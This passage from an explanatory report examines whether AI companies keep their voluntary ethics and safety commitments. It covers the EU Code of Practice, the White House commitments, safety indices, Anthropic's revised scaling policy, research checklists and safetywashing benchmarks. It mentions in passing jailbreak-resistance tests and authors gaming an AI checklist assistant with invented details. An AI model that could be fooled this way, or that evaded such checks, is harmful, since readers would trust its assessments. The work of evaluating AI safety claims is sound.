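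By early August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that calls itself a signatory may therefore have accepted only one chapter of the Code.

Signing the Code has practical advantages. A signatory can use it to demonstrate that it meets its duties, while a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

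Signing the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, because the Act reserves that for harmonised standards and common specifications. The Commission describes the Code as a practical tool similar to a standard, which is a fair description of its contents, but the two would work differently in a dispute. If the Commission doubted a signatory's safety measures, the company could point to the Code, but the Commission wouldn't presume that the company complied.

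Signing the Code is also only a promise to act in a certain way. It carries more weight than Pellworth's "aligned with" because the commitments are written down in detail and a public authority can investigate and punish breaches of the underlying duties. Those duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so during the Code's first year a signatory that fell short risked mainly its reputation.

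Even a detailed code needs interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a report on just one of the code's commitments, which concerns who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under the commitment's three measures, companies must define and assign four kinds of responsibility (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people concerned enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

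An assessor could check the assignment of responsibilities in an afternoon by asking for four names and the documents that give those people their powers. Checking for "enough resources" is harder, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether a company has a healthy risk culture. The report interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and adds a detailed checklist for the assignment of responsibilities. Such work turns a principle into an auditable requirement, but it came more than a year after companies had signed.

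If Pellworth built version 4.0 on a language model from a signatory of the Code, it might still advertise software "powered by a model covered by the EU Code of Practice". The statement could be true, but the signature would concern the model and its maker. Pellworth would remain the provider of the ranking software, and an employer would still have to ask Pellworth how the software treats applicants.

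## How often do companies do what they declared?

Nobody seems to have measured how often sellers of recruitment software do what they declare. Researchers have mostly studied the largest AI developers, which make more promises and attract more scrutiny, so the results apply only loosely to a company like Pellworth. The studies also differ in what they count as failure, from a broken promise to a missing web page.

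### What would prove ethics washing?

Critics often call a declaration without matching conduct "ethics washing". Ben Wagner, who studies technology and human rights, warned in 2018 that ethical frameworks were becoming an easy alternative to regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, described a case in a 2019 newspaper article. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the group replaced them with milder "critical concerns" after industry members objected. Metzinger concluded that industry was cultivating ethical debates to delay effective laws.

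In 2020, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti used the term "ethics washing" for companies' use of ethical language to make self-regulation look sufficient. Bietti also warned against "ethics bashing", which means dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse the word. Dismissing ethics makes it harder for critics to state their own complaint, because anyone who objects that Pellworth treats applicants unfairly needs some view of what fairness requires, and moral philosophy is one place where people develop and test such views.

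To prove ethics washing, a critic would have to show that a company made a declaration, that it acted against the declaration or never acted on it, and that it made the declaration to gain reputation or avoid regulation. A copy of the product page would prove Pellworth's declaration. If someone requested a risk assessment and none existed, that would be good evidence about its conduct. Proving the purpose would take something like an email in which a manager suggests naming the NIST framework, which nobody at the company has read, to win a contract.

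Researchers sometimes use the term "ethics washing" with less evidence. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) report "significant ethics washing" in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, a case study of OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025. They analysed 424 articles from the company's website and 30 of its publications. Sixteen of the articles (3.8%) contained a form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. In 2024 the articles mentioned "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times.

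These counts show how OpenAI presents itself but not what its engineers do. They are also odd evidence of ethics washing, since a company that rarely mentions ethics is hardly using the word to improve its reputation. OpenAI might be using "safety" that way, but checking would require comparing its statements about safety with its safety work, which Wilfley and colleagues leave to future research.

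Even a proven gap between a company's words and conduct can have causes other than ethics washing. Frimpong identifies one such cause as "ethics suppression", in which real ethical oversight loses authority under competitive pressure. The evidence includes Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell after it had published AI principles in 2018. (Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.) But Frimpong chose only companies with documented disputes over governance, so it is unsurprising that all four showed signs of conflict.

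In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) looked for an explanation of the gap that doesn't depend on commercial motives. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, a field where most people share a strong ethical purpose. They argue that people's professions and institutions influence which problems they recognise as ethical. For example, software may treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A developer may see the choice of features as purely technical.

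The same could happen at Pellworth if an engineer trained the ranking model to predict whom employers hired in the past, without noticing that this treats those employers' old preferences as the definition of a good applicant. The company would then fall short of its declared fairness without anyone having meant to deceive. Intent is relevant to a charge of ethics washing, but it doesn't change the rank of the applicant in 140th place.

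### Kept, broken, unverifiable or revised

A headline such as "AI companies fail to keep their promises" can describe several different findings. Suppose Pellworth made four specific promises in 2025 and a researcher checked them a year later.

| Promise | What the researcher finds | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a bias test of version 3.1 | The test is on the website, including its poor result | Kept |
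| Answer rejected applicants' questions within 14 days | Pellworth answers 20 of 50 requests in time | Broken |
| Train every engineer to avoid discrimination | Pellworth publishes nothing about training and doesn't reply to questions | Unverifiable |
| Hold back version 4.0 if it fails the four-fifths rule | Two weeks before the test, Pellworth changes "hold back" to "review carefully" | Revised |

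A researcher who gives a point for each promise that public evidence shows was kept would score Pellworth at 25%. Pellworth would get the same score whether it had broken the other three promises or had kept all four and published evidence of only one. An employer needs to know which is true, because it can ask for missing training records but can't undo 30 unanswered requests.

### The White House commitments

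The most detailed study of AI companies' promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used this kind of scoring. It examined eight commitments that 15 companies made to the US government in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

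The White House hadn't specified what would count as keeping these promises, so Wang and colleagues took 30 phrases from the commitments and wrote criteria for each. For example, a company met the criteria for "empowering" trust and safety teams if it named such a team and indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company 0 or 1 on each of the 30 indicators, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. That is too much disagreement for auditable requirements, and Wang and colleagues name the vague wording of the commitments as a main reason.

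In the published version, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. Another version of the paper gives 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The averages for six of the commitments varied widely:

| Commitment | Average score | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half of the companies don't make models that produce them |
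| Reporting publicly on models | 64% | The companies had promised to publish this information |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Every company got a point for joining the same consortium |
| Testing for dangerous behaviour | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Companies may keep security measures secret |

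A score of 0 means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with a low score may have kept its promises without publishing evidence that it did. If every point awarded was deserved, the companies fulfilled at least 52% of the indicators on average, and possibly all of them.

Even the lower figure may be too high. Eight companies received full credit for marking AI-made audio and images, although they make no models that produce them. Those 32 points don't measure whether the companies would keep the promise, and without them the share of points awarded falls from 53% to 50%. The researchers also gave credit for a positive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual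 exploitation.

A company's silence is the strongest evidence of a breach under the commitment on public reporting, because the company promised to publish. Apple's 14% there is therefore stronger evidence of a breach than its zero for protecting model weights. But the commitments covered only models more powerful than earlier ones, so a missing report is a breach only if the company had released such a model.

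The figure for model weights is also inconsistent, at 17% in the abstract but 23% in one version's score table. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has 100% in the table but is among the 11 companies listed with zero in the text. Either way, most companies had published nothing adequate. This is partly excusable, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators for this commitment, so some disclosure seems possible.

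### What companies report about themselves

Researchers can also ask companies directly what they have done. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments or the accord on deceptive AI in elections that technology companies had announced in Munich that February. It asked what specific actions they had taken under each numbered commitment and planned to use their written answers to judge whether they had fulfilled the commitments.

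The replies varied in how much could be checked. Amazon (2025) described "extensive in-house testing" of its models but gave no results and didn't address the commitments by number. Arm, which designs computer chips, sent a paragraph about its work on tracing the origin of digital content. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, referred to an earlier update on its election work.

Google answered the White House commitments one by one, which makes its reply easier to check. But under the commitment to share information about risks, it listed that it had signed another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Pellworth would be doing something similar if it cited its support for the OECD principles as evidence that it follows the NIST framework. Amazon cited its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which doesn't show that it kept any particular promise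 about elections.

These letters show what each company was willing to state on the record, which a journalist can later compare with events, but not what happened inside the company. Wang and colleagues found that even companies' claims about public documents could be too generous. Salesforce, for example, counted its reward programme for reporting security faults towards the White House commitments without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems.

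Companies that report under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. A September 2025 OECD report by Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito compared the first 20 organisations' submissions. Such a comparison can show which practices companies describe as normal, and it is easier to hold a company to a dated answer than to an undated web page. But the reports can't show how often companies comply with the code, because reporting is voluntary and a company with little to describe can stay out.

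### Grades for transparency and safety

Outside groups publish regular rankings of AI companies, so readers can follow changes over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models, such as the sources of the training data. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

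Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several others harder to meet, so the fall is not measured on a like-for-like basis. But some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Companies can do well in one study and badly in another. IBM, which came first for transparency, scored 53% on the White House commitments and zero on testing for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI led on the White House commitments, but in 2025 it came second to last among the six companies included in all three editions of the transparency index. The studies cover different dates, which may explain part of the difference. They also measure different things, and a company can publish a lot about its training data without having anyone outside test the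 model.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than disclosure. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a questionnaire, which five answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, whistleblowing and plans for extreme risks. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

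Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

These grades measure companies against the experts' idea of good practice, not against the companies' own promises. A company could promise very little, keep every promise and still get an F. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's policy.

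The index is more useful for checking the Seoul commitments. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to each publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Seven of the nine companies in the index had signed, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai still had not published a framework in 2026.

Z.ai's missed deadline is close to proof of a broken promise, because the company had committed to publishing a particular kind of document by a particular date. Readers can check this without inside access, and confidentiality doesn't excuse failing to publish what it had promised.

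xAI is a harder case. It has published a framework, but the institute criticises it for lacking any procedure that connects a breach of a danger threshold to a decision about release. The company kept the promise to publish, but the framework gives outsiders little reason to expect that it would stop a dangerous model. Across the seven signatories, the experts' grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for Mistral, so a signature on the Seoul commitments was a poor guide to what a company would produce.

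### Promises revised before they took effect

Anthropic's promise to pause, made in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, is the best-known example of a revised commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

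Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review, plus an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

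Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be a less safe world, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said the industry had not reached the agreement on risks it had once hoped for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

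The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought the company had broken a promise. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, since Anthropic had seemed the most likely to keep its own.

Anthropic broke its promise if the condition for a pause had already been met by 24 February, because the old policy would then have required it to pause. Otherwise, it only revised its policy, withdrawing the promise before it had to act on it. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because the company did most of the testing and judged its own protections. GovAI also notes that the original policy included a commitment to update it regularly, so nobody could have assumed the text would stay the same.

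Anthropic makes a serious argument that a careful company that stops alone may lose customers, researchers and influence over how others build AI, while those others build the dangerous models anyway. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. The promise to pause was valuable to outsiders because it was supposed to hold even when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic removed it to avoid that disadvantage. Someone who chose to work for Anthropic in 2024 because of that promise got less than they had reason to expect, even if the company was right to remove it.

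If every company will pause only after its competitors do, no company has to go first. The Future of Life Institute raises this objection to more recent statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in support of a possible pause. These statements all depend on several companies in several countries stopping together under terms that everyone can verify, and none specifies what would trigger the pause.

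According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reads this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable alternative in place. Yet Anthropic has the highest grade in the same index. A company that revises an ambitious promise may still be more careful than one that never made any, so counting revisions alone would favour companies that commit to nothing.

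Because companies revise their promises, readers also need to know which version a company means. Anthropic lists three more versions of its policy between April and May 2026. If Pellworth bought a language model from Anthropic and told customers that its supplier "follows a Responsible Scaling Policy", that would have been true in both 2024 and 2026, but a customer who remembered the pause commitment would now be wrong about what the policy contains. Anthropic publishes the old versions, with changes marked for the recent ones, so readers can see what it removed, whereas Pellworth can edit its product page without leaving a record.

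### When declarations changed practice

It is hard to tell whether a declaration made a company behave better, because companies that already behave well have less to lose by signing. In the White House study, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed that September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

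Some actions match a promise closely. In July 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to sharing information about risks with governments. They later signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body created after the commitment, test their models directly. They might have agreed to the tests anyway, but the commitment at least made a refusal harder to explain.

The clearest measured change followed outside pressure rather than a company's promise. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Wan and colleagues report that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and that every company also in the 2023 edition disclosed something new. The average score rose from 37 to 58, and some companies set up internal procedures for preparing the reports.

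Part of that increase took little effort. Several companies, for example, clarified that they hadn't used human labour to create training data. A year later, the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Employers could put the same kind of pressure on Pellworth. If 50 customers asked for its bias tests every year, the company would probably start keeping them ready, but it might stop once the customers lost interest.

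Voluntary promises can also influence the law. GovAI writes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In this case legislators drew on the frameworks to write regulation, whereas Wagner had worried that companies would use ethical frameworks to escape it. Anthropic can't rewrite those laws on its own, as it could its own policy in February 2026.

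## How reliable are ethics and compliance claims in research papers?

Researchers also declare conformity in their papers, and companies quote these claims. Suppose Pellworth's engineers submit a paper about a prototype ranking model to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. They include a paragraph on the model's effects on society, a completed conference checklist, and a table in which they claim that the model meets the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. If NeurIPS accepts the paper, Pellworth can call its approach "peer-reviewed", but reviewers mainly judge whether the research is sound and new, and they don't inspect the company or its software.

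### Impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement. According to Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), the aim was for researchers to reflect on the good and bad consequences their work might have. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, they analysed a sample of 300 statements and recorded how positive, specific and certain the predictions were, which areas they covered (such as bias, privacy or labour), and what remedies the researchers recommended. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements and compared them by subject, location and type of employer.

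Both studies analysed what researchers wrote, so they can show whether a paper mentions bias but not whether the system is biased. An impact statement is also largely a forecast, so a reviewer has nothing to check if Pellworth's engineers write that their model "could help employers notice overlooked talent".

Without a requirement, researchers wrote much less about society. Birhane and colleagues (2022) studied 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and a similar conference, and found that 15% connected their project to a societal need and 1% discussed possible harm. Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers, according to an early version of the study cited in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). The requirement therefore probably led researchers to write about harms they would otherwise have left out. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that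 such a requirement also needs good incentives, clear guidance and open discussion.

### What a checklist answer shows

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. Researchers answer "Yes", "No" or "NA" to each question and justify each answer in one or two sentences. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference rejects any paper without a checklist, according to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

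The 15 questions in the 2024 NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024), vary widely in how easy they are to check. One asks whether the paper gives enough information about the computing resources behind each experiment, which a reviewer can look up in a few minutes. Another asks whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. Answering "Yes" claims conformity with the whole code, and a sentence or two of justification is very little support for that claim.

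In *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah tested how well language models can verify checklist answers. GPT-4 answered checklist questions about 15 NeurIPS papers and was right in 86.6% of 119 cases. That figure measures how well the model reads papers, not how often researchers answer truthfully. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that such a checker only establishes whether a paper claims to report error bars, and that someone who invented the results could fill in the checklist just as easily.

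Checking the work itself is much harder. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to reproduce 133 results from conference papers. For 68 of them, a full reproduction would have taken more time or resources than the audit had. The code failed to run for 85 results, but the agent classified 68 of those failures as requiring nothing from the researchers, so a failed reproduction is weak evidence that a claim is false. A successful run doesn't prove a claim true either, since three of the 48 successful runs required action because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper. No comparable audit of the ethics answers seems to exist.

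### Can an unverified statement still be useful?

Defenders of ethics statements and checklists argue that they make researchers think about possible harms. This can help even if nobody checks the statement. An engineer at Pellworth who has to write about possible harms may realise that the model penalises career breaks, and fix it before submitting the paper.

Goldberg and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Before the 2024 conference, researchers could submit a paper to an AI assistant that commented on their checklist answers. The assistant received 234 submissions, and 78 people answered a survey afterwards. Over 70% of them said they would revise their paper or their answers, and 35 described specific changes. The respondents were volunteers reporting their intentions, and they had received feedback that most people who fill in a checklist don't get.

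In 40 cases researchers submitted a paper twice, and their justifications were usually much longer the second time. The researchers could have improved their papers, but Goldberg and colleagues also showed that an author could make the assistant more lenient by having AI rewrite the justifications with invented details. A reader who sees only a longer justification can't tell whether the paper improved or the details were invented.

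### Testing two compliance tables

Some papers link a proposed system to several frameworks. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* proposes automated checks, called "gates", that a model must pass at each stage of development, and includes a table linking them to the AI Act and the NIST framework. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a machine-readable document that sets out the rules for an AI agent. Each section is linked to parts of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Act, which is supposed to allow "automated validation of compliance claims".

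| Question | *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* | *Policy Cards* |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged the match? | The paper itself | The paper itself |
| Against what? | Topics such as "human oversight; records" | Clauses or functions of the three frameworks |
| With what evidence? | Records of passed and failed checks | A completed document in a fixed format |
| What could the evidence show? | That a model passed the tests its developers chose | That the document has the required entries |

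The gates could produce useful evidence, but someone still has to decide whether passing a "bias" gate satisfies Article 10, which depends on the test and the threshold.

The claim in *Policy Cards* is too strong if "compliance" means compliance with the law. Software can check that a card has a correctly formatted entry for human oversight, but that doesn't show that the product works as described. Pellworth could enter "a recruiter reviews every ranking", and the card would pass even though the recruiter's screen doesn't allow any changes. As with any crosswalk, tracing a section to a clause also doesn't show that the section covers everything in the clause.

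ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations, so a research prototype can't conform to it. A ranking model, for example, has no top management to adopt a policy and no internal auditors. Pellworth or a university could conform, but a paper about a model is poor evidence that either does. *Traccia* (2026), which proposes a platform for collecting governance evidence, points out that the standard provides no way to obtain technical evidence about a product. A tool could supply some of that evidence, so a paper could reasonably claim that its tool "produces logs that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit could use".

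Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and generally also research and testing before a system goes on the market. Pellworth's prototype may therefore have no high-risk duties to fulfil. The engineers could still write that they had designed it to meet Article 14, and describe the test they used. For the NIST framework, Dhiman lists the evidence as documented outcomes and "self-attested alignment", so a table in a paper adds little to what the company could already say about itself.

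Even the clause numbers in a paper can be wrong. A table in Finch and Butt's review cites Article 29 for the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems, but the text correctly cites Article 26. Article 29 set out those duties in the Commission's original proposal, but in the final Act it covers applications to become a notified body. Finch and Butt also cite a finding that ALTAI, a self-assessment list from a European Commission expert group, does not cover 69% of known AI security vulnerabilities, so a research team could answer every question on it honestly and still miss most of those vulnerabilities.

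No study seems to have measured how often papers that claim to meet several frameworks are right. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits a related problem, how academic papers report what AI models can do. It would be fairly simple to audit compliance tables in a similar way, by having two assessors separately check each row against the relevant clause and the evidence in the paper. Until someone does this, readers have to check the rows that matter themselves.

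### Who pays for the research?

Industry funding is another reason to look closely at such claims. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined the computer science faculty of four leading North American universities, using a list of 14 large technology companies and information from researchers' websites.

| Faculty with known funding | Direct funding from these companies | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
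|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The often-quoted 97% includes internships and scholarships from many years ago. Researchers who had published on AI ethics were no more or less likely to have direct funding than AI researchers in general. Their group was also small, and the funding of another 16 was unknown, so the true share with direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

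Abdalla and Abdalla compare the companies with the tobacco industry, which funded research partly to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect and that they can't prove intent. They argue that researchers who need grants may avoid questions that funders dislike, even if nobody asks them to. This is plausible, but they measured financial ties, not how those ties affected what researchers wrote. Measuring that effect would require comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers on the same question.

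### When a safety score measures capability

A paper can also report a genuine measurement that supports a different claim from the one it makes. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as presenting gains in an AI model's general capability as progress in safety, and tests how many safety benchmarks would allow this.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard method called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of the 12 results along which the models differed most:

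capability score = w₁ × result₁ + w₂ × result₂ + … + w₁₂ × result₁₂

This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then (without ties):

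ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

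| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
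| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could raise its score on one of these by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. The negative figures mean more capable models did worse.

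The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had only a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score adds p × (1 − p) to the calibration error, where p is the chance of being right. If one model is always 90% confident and another is always 60% confident, and each is right that often, both are perfectly calibrated. But the added term is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better (lower) Brier score.

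### Objections, and what later studies found

Safety can improve even when the correlation is high. If a larger model gives fewer false answers about medicines, patients benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve properties such as truthfulness, but they object to calling this safety research. They also object to assuming that overall risk has fallen, because the same models contain more knowledge about weapons. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores wouldn't correlate with anything either.

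If researchers apply a safety method to one model and its score rises, a larger model can't be the explanation, as it could be when they compare different models. Ren and colleagues reply that people ignore rules about how to use a benchmark once it becomes popular. For comparison with its ambiguous questions, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a set of questions whose answers are in the text. Scores on this set have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety measure.

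The sample is another weakness. Thirteen of the 26 chat models belong to the Qwen1.5 and Llama families, and models in a family have much in common, so the study has fewer than 26 independent observations. Later work shows how much the choice of sample can matter. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents and at first found that models that did well on one safety benchmark tended to do badly on another, but the correlation went from −0.64 across seven models to 0.02 across 18.

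They also found that the link with capability depends on the metric. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The main score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score. Some safety tests seemed to measure more than capability. After adjustment for general knowledge, the models' scores for not completing harmful tasks still correlated at 0.72 with their resistance to jailbreaks, though both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

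The largest follow-up partly supports Ren and colleagues. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks under the same label. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that answers "John" may be biased or may reason poorly.

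But Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model, predicted correlations better than its topic did. Two benchmarks may therefore correlate because they share a format, so a high correlation with capability isn't always evidence that a test measures capability.

A safety score can mislead even if it has nothing to do with capability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 19.4% of those about violence and extremism. With the frequencies they use, this gives about one unrefused request in 91,000 queries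 for self-harm and one in 650 for violence. The table's figure for violence is more than seven times too high, but readers can correct it because the paper includes the formula and inputs.

Suppose Pellworth's engineers replace the language model in their prototype with a larger one, BBQ accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, and their paper reports that the software has become fairer. But the larger model may just be better at reading, and the score doesn't show how it ranks real applicants. To support the claim, the engineers could keep the same language model, apply their fairness method, and compare the shortlists before and after.

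## What happens when a declaration is false, or is offered as a defence?

Pellworth's statement that its AI is aligned with four texts was voluntary, but advertising or securities law applies to such a statement once a company uses it to win customers or investors. California also requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and Texas lets a company cite a framework in its own defence.

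### When breaking a code misleads consumers

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) treats a company as misleading consumers if it undertakes to be bound by a code of conduct, says so in its marketing, and then breaks a commitment in the code (Article 6(2)(b)). The commitment must be firm and verifiable, so a pledge to "strive for fairness" would not count. The breach must also be likely to affect what the average consumer decides to buy. If an industry code required members to publish a bias test within 30 days of each release, a member that published none could fall under this rule.

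Annex I of the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to show that they would affect anyone's decision. A company may not falsely claim to have signed a code, or display a quality mark without authorisation. It also may not claim that a public or private body has approved its product when none has. Claiming to be "certified by NIST" would break this last rule, because NIST doesn't certify anyone.

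Other false statements fall under Article 6(1), the general ban on misleading consumers, which also covers statements that are literally true but likely to deceive. Authorities can order a company to stop making such statements without proving that it meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. Under Article 12, they can also demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company can't supply it.

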